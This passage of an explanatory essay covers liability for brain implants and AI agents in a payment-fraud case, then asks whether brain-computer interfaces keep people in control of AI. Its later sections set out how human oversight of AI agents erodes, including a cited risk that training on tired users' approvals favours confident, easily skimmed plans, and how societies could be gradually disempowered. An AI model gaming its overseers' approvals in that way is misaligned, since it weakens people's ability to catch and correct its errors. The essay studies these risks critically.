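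*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter with FDA premarket approval that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. He and his wife sued under New York law, alleging that Medtronic had been careless in designing, making and labelling the catheter. A federal statute forbids states to impose requirements on a medical device that differ from, or add to, federal ones. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the statute bars lawsuits like theirs, because a jury that found the approved design unsafe would in effect be requiring a different one. In the Court's view, Congress had given the FDA the job of weighing a device's benefits against its risks.

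In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that Congress had not meant to take away patients' long-standing right to compensation. Under the ruling, a patient can still sue a manufacturer that broke the federal requirements, for instance by building a device differently from the approved design, if state law also treats this as a wrong. The patient can also sue a surgeon for a careless operation.

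How far *Riegel* applies to a brain implant depends on its route to market. Deep brain stimulators have premarket approval, so American patients will find it hard to challenge an approved design. Precision Neuroscience, a BCI company, obtained 510(k) clearance in 2025 for electrodes that doctors can leave on the brain's surface for up to 30 days. The Supreme Court decided in 1996 that 510(k) clearance, a less demanding process, usually doesn't block claims about a device's design. Neuralink's implant is still experimental. Some courts have blocked claims over experimental devices too, but US research rules forbid consent forms that waive participants' right to sue for negligence.

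When a decoder keeps learning, it is less clear what design the FDA approved. The FDA can approve a plan for future software changes along with the device. If an update goes beyond the plan, a patient could argue that the maker broke a federal requirement, a claim that *Riegel* allows. If the decoder learned badly but stayed within the plan, the maker could argue that the FDA had accepted that risk. It is uncertain how courts will treat these arguments.

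In Europe, by contrast, approval doesn't generally protect a manufacturer from a claim over a defect. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, that if a group of such devices has a potential defect, a court can treat each one as defective without proof that it would fail. The court also allowed claims for the cost of surgery to replace the devices. A patient with a faulty brain implant could therefore receive compensation in Europe but have a similar lawsuit dismissed in the United States.

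If the implant is connected to an AI agent, the device maker may be able to rely on *Riegel*, but the agent's provider can't, because nobody has approved the agent as part of the device. An American patient might then have to prove which of the two programs made the mistake before she knew whether she could sue.

An implant user might also want to undo a transaction. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system can cancel the transaction if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report it promptly and must not have benefited from the transaction. The rule fits a typing error, such as entering 100 instead of 10. If a decoder turned "hold" into "buy" on a shop's website, the user could argue that the rule protects her, and the shop could reply that the error was her equipment's,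 not hers. A confirmation step would help the user catch the error, and it would help the shop legally because she can't cancel under this rule if she had a chance to correct the error.

### Allocating the €40,000

If the fraudster has disappeared with the money, the company usually still owes the supplier, because paying a stranger doesn't cancel a debt. Some American courts instead put the loss on whichever business could more easily have prevented the fraud. That might be the supplier if the fraudster got in through its poorly protected email account.

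The company is unlikely to recover much from its bank. In the EU, a bank that sends money to the account number it received has generally carried out the payment correctly, even if the number was wrong. A bank that failed to offer the required check of the payee's name may have to refund the money, but not if the company had opted out of the check.

The company could sometimes try to recover the loss from the clerk, but several European countries limit what an employee owes for an ordinary careless mistake.

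So the company usually bears the loss first, and the form of coupling matters mainly when the company tries to pass some of that loss on. The table assumes that an outside provider supplied the system.

| Form | Fairly settled | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The clerk made the payment for the company, which can't blame the program for it | Whether a provider owes anything for bad advice when its terms leave the checking to the customer |
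| Approval | Her approval normally binds the company, even if she didn't read the request | Whether a screen that hid the new account number makes the provider partly liable |
| Delegation | A program can bind its user without human review in nearly every US state; in California, neither company nor provider can plead that it acted autonomously | How to divide the loss between the company that set the limits, the agent's provider and the payment firm |
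| Implant | In the US, premarket approval blocks many claims about a device's design; the EU directive doesn't cover a purely financial loss | Whether a payment that the decoder produced against the clerk's intention was her act at all |

The arguments for making the provider pay differ between the first three forms. With advice, the provider can say that the clerk had the invoice in front of her and was free to ignore the program. With approval, that defense depends on what the screen showed. With delegation, nobody looked at the payment, so the provider has to rely on the company's earlier choice of limits and on its own contract terms. The company would have its best case against the provider if it had instructed the agent to stop whenever a supplier's bank details changed and the agent did not stop. Even then, the cap on liability could leave the company with most of the loss.

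Unlike the others, the implant makes it unclear whether the user acted at all. Liability for negligence normally depends on whether a person acted carelessly, and courts don't usually treat a movement that someone couldn't control, such as one during a seizure, as that person's act. If a clerk tried to choose "hold" and the decoder selected "pay", she could compare the selection to such a movement. The company could answer that she knew the decoder sometimes made mistakes and should have asked for a confirmation step, just as a driver who knows she has seizures may be careless to drive at all. That answer would be weaker if the company had chosen the payment software and refused to add a confirmation step.

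## Whether closer coupling keeps people in control over time

Some technology leaders argue that people will have to connect their brains to AI systems to keep any control over them. They expect AI to think and communicate so much faster than people that an unaided person won't be able to take part in its decisions. Whether an implant would help depends on what makes people slow.

### The argument for merging

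Elon Musk describes this as the long-term purpose of Neuralink. In August 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for people to speak. The AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second and a person at only a few bits, so it would be "like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years.

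Fortune (2024) reports a nearer-term prediction from Musk that within a year or two, someone with an implant would beat a professional video-game player by reacting faster. Reacting faster is different from communicating more. A signal that doesn't have to travel from the brain to the hand arrives sooner, but the player may not make any more decisions per minute.

Musk also has a political motive for merging humans with AI. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes his warning that humans could end up like other primates, which live in small habitats and zoos because humans became much smarter. He hopes merging will bring a "democratization of intelligence", so that nobody has a monopoly on it.

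In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called merging with AI "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected conflict between two species if both wanted to dominate. He counted close friendship with a chatbot as merging, as well as electrodes in the brain. Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, a company that develops brain interfaces, so he has a financial interest in the idea.

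Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more cautious case in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He suggested that people could start with tools that respond to them continuously and later move to brain-computer interfaces. If people contribute at every step, he argued, they have less reason to hand high-level planning to an AI, and the AI is less likely to act against human values. His version depends less on speed than Musk's, and a company could try the first part with ordinary software. The technologist Trent McConaghy puts competition first. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he discusses his essay on brain-computer interfaces as a way to "compete with Artificial Super Intelligence".

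### Bostrom's objections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that brain implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. Surgery can cause infections and bleeding, and he cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. A severely disabled person may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit. Bostrom thought people could get most of the benefits more safely by using a computer outside the body with their eyes and hands.

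He also argued that sending more information into the brain would do little to speed up thinking. The retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. To use much more information, a person would have to upgrade almost every part of the brain that interprets it. A device that could do this would amount to a human-level AI, which would work just as well outside the skull.

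Defenders of implants reply that surgery will become safer, and that medical uses will fund the technology until treatment gradually becomes enhancement. Neuralink's growing trials give this some support, but their participants have serious disabilities, so the trials provide little evidence about whether anyone else would benefit. Another reply is that Bostrom's point about the retina concerns only input. People take in far more than they can express, so an implant might still let them express thoughts faster than speech or hand movements allow.

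### How fast people think, speak and read

If people's thoughts formed faster than their bodies could express them, people should be much faster at tasks that need little movement. Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from several decades of research in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and found no such difference.

These estimates count only information that affects the task. For example, they ignore how hard a typist hits a key, because that doesn't change the text. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

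Laboratory researchers have measured simpler actions since the 1950s. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains, Hick found that reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies that people process information at a constant rate. Fitts measured aiming movements in a similar way, dividing the difficulty of reaching a target, in bits, by the time taken.

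| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Choosing a response in a reaction test | About 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Aiming movements in the laboratory | 10–12 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Neuralink's figure for an ordinary mouse, 8 to 10 bits per second, is close to the laboratory figures for aiming. Some of the variation in the table comes from different ways of counting bits. For example, listening appears to be three times slower than speaking, although people can follow what others say. The listening figure assumes one bit per character, while the speaking figure comes from a study that took less account of how context makes words predictable.

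Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests separate perception from movement. A competitor studies the cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in that time, or about 11.8 bits per second. If his hands had been the main limit, looking should have taken far less time than moving.

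Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that people have far more thoughts than they can express and only need a faster outlet. A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if they could have them all, but thoughts come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which is slow enough for a telephone to handle.

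Musk told Fridman that people average less than one bit per second over a day. That is plausible, since someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, at five characters a word and one bit a character, averages 0.93 bits per second. But she can speak at about 13 bits per second, so she uses only about 7 per cent of her speaking capacity. Her average is low because she spends much of the day sleeping, listening or silent, which a faster channel wouldn't change.

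Scientists disagree about how far the limit extends. Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Those higher rates could matter for a robotic leg, but less for approving a payment. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could bypass the limit on conscious thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) is more cautious, noting that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. They therefore can't exclude a faster stream of plans inside the brain, though nobody has yet measured one.

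The limit is a problem for the companies that make implants, and at least one, Paradromics, discusses it openly. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which the company published, Angle notes that people stay below 50 bits per second across a wide range of tasks, less than a twenty-thousandth of the megabit per second Musk hoped for.

### Reading an agent's work

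Suppose an AI agent writes 50 words a second, and the accounts clerk reads 250 words a minute. Her share of its output is

(250 / 60) / 50 ≈ 4.2 / 50 ≈ 1/12.

A person who read for eight hours without stopping would get through 120,000 words. An agent could write that many in 40 minutes, so a company would need twelve such readers to keep up with one agent.

Faster output from her brain would barely help. She takes two minutes to read a 500-word plan and one second to click "approve" or "reject", so an implant that made the click instantaneous would cut her total time from 121 seconds to 120. To shorten the reading time, the implant would have to speed up her understanding, which Bostrom thought would require rebuilding most of the brain.

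She could keep pace by reading summaries a twelfth as long. But if the agent writes the summaries, it also determines what they leave out, which might include the supplier's new account number. A separate program that flagged every change of bank details would give her more control than a faster connection to the agent.

More electrodes may also let a decoder read things that the user hasn't decided to say. Jiang distinguishes between the number of signals a device records, the number of brain states a decoder can tell apart, and what a person selects, confirms and authorises. A word may be active in the user's brain because they are reading it, considering it or holding it back. An agent can wait for the user to confirm the word, which limits how fast the two can work together, or it can act sooner, which is faster but leaves out the user's decision.

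Jiang accepts that prediction can help, for instance by anticipating the next word or correcting an error, and that implants could improve communication for people whose bodies no longer respond. He argues only that these gains won't keep growing in proportion to the number of electrodes.

### Kitamura's comparison of ways to keep up

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) compares three kinds of augmentation and asks which would let people compete with an AI that improves exponentially. The three are a brain-machine interface, a brain organoid (tissue grown from stem cells, which surgeons would join to the brain) and a hybrid of the two.

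He assumes that only the user's own brain can do the processing that makes her consent valid. Let Φ be her brain's capacity and F the information it exchanges with the machine. Her brain has to handle that exchange, so F can't be greater than Φ. If her capacity to consent, *g*, rises with both quantities, then

*g*(Φ, F) ≤ *g*(Φ, Φ).

The machine's power doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so her brain limits what she can validly agree to, however powerful the machine becomes. An organoid would raise this limit because Kitamura counts the added tissue as part of her brain. He also assumes that a larger organoid poses a greater risk to her identity, so he favours the hybrid, in which a machine supplies some of the extra capacity and the organoid can be smaller.

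These results come from the assumptions, since Kitamura measured nothing. Nobody knows whether added tissue would be any more hers than a chip. The hybrid also mainly delays the risk to identity rather than controlling it. If AI capacity keeps doubling, an organoid that supplies half of the extra capacity she needs reaches any given size only about one doubling later than an organoid that supplies all of it.

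The inequality is still useful because it separates what a person and a machine can do together from what the person can knowingly agree to. But the person may not need to match the machine to consent. A patient can validly consent to an operation without knowing everything the surgeon knows, if someone explains the main risks and she is free to refuse.

### Losing the skill to intervene

A person can also lose control gradually while every device works as intended. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described one way this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. An operator who seldom runs the process by hand gets worse at it, yet she has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and she needs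 the most skill.

Bainbridge also cited research in which even motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening. She noted that the supervisors of her time had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

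A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that experts' unaided performance can decline within months of adopting an AI system. Doctors at four Polish centres began using a system that marks possible growths during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies they did *without* the system before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

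The difference of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had only become less attentive when the system was off.

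*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It adds that the decline could reinforce itself, because developers may treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train it accordingly. If tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training will favour such plans, which make careful review even less likely. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't demonstrate it in a working product.

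One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. The paper answers that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. People seem most likely to adapt where mistakes quickly become obvious, but a payment to a fraudster can go unnoticed for weeks.

Organisations can slow the decline by having staff regularly do the work without AI, rotating them between tasks, and limiting how long anyone supervises the AI. The accounts department could process one day's invoices by hand each month. This takes staff time, which a manager who sees no errors may find hard to justify.

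### Competition to remove people

Even skilled people may lose their role if a system works better or faster without them, as has happened in chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little in ordinary games.

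Some AI researchers use the term *cyborg period* for the time when people and AI together outperform either alone. It ends when AI alone does as well as the two together. Different kinds of work may enter and leave this period at different times, and some may never leave it.

The period can end even if the person gets no worse. In the earlier example, the clerk was right on 80 of 100 invoices and the system on 90. For her overrides to help, she had to be more than 2.25 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Suppose the system improves to 99 and their errors remain independent. They now disagree on an average of 20.6 invoices, with the system right on 19.8 of them and the clerk on 0.8. She would have to be more than 24.75 times (19.8 / 0.8) as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

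The clerk's check can still be worth doing when errors are expensive. Suppose checking 100 invoices costs €200, or €2 each. A clerk who corrected every error she could would prevent 0.8 errors on average, which would save €32,000 if each error costs €40,000, but only €16 if each costs €20. A sensible company would keep a well-designed check on large payments and drop it for small ones.

Competition may push companies further than this. If an agent finishes a job in one minute and then waits ten minutes for approval, a rival that skips the approval can deliver in one minute instead of eleven. Each company may remove its human check to keep its customers, even if all of them would prefer a rule requiring everyone to keep one. Zheng and Meister expect roads to change as well. Engineers built them for human drivers, who process about 10 bits per second, and could rebuild them for much faster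 machines once the last human driver retires. People would then have to stay off those roads.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. Businesses have needed workers and customers, and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had a reason to serve people's interests. That reason weakens if AI takes over these roles, even if no AI system disobeys anyone and each replacement looks sensible at the time. People's loss of influence in one area can also spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws that would have protected those workers.

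This is an argument about incentives, and no society has yet tested it. People would still own property and vote, and they could use AI to defend their interests. These powers might protect them for a long time, but they depend on courts, parliaments and news media that could also come to rely on AI. Implants offer little protection against losing control in this way, because a clerk whose implant makes her slightly faster would still add delay and expense to a process that can run without her.

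### Setting goals instead of checking steps

The main counter-argument is that people can give up individual decisions and still choose the goals and limits. Musk suggested something similar when he told Fridman that people might remain useful to AI as a "source of will".

Slow communication does not rule out this role. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one option from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). According to Jiang, the brain already directs the body this way. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses a few turns per second, while the spinal cord, trained movements and sense of touch handle the finger movements. A manager could similarly direct a thousand agents with a few well-chosen instructions. But after years of practice, her hand reliably does what she intends and she notices at once when it slips, whereas an agent can misunderstand a goal for weeks before she finds out.

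AI companies say their own research is moving in this direction. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reports that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of it Claude led. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its system can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

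All of these figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit from appearing to make fast progress. The figures suggest that people's role is shrinking but that many long tasks still need them. They don't show whether people intervened to help the agent finish, such as by correcting a faulty file path, or to exercise judgement about goals, such as by stopping a pointless experiment.

If people intervene less often over time, the agents may have improved, or their supervisors may have become less able to spot mistakes. A company could distinguish these explanations by having researchers repeat a random sample of the agents' work without AI. This would also give the researchers the practice they need to recognise a bad result, which they can't get from setting goals alone.
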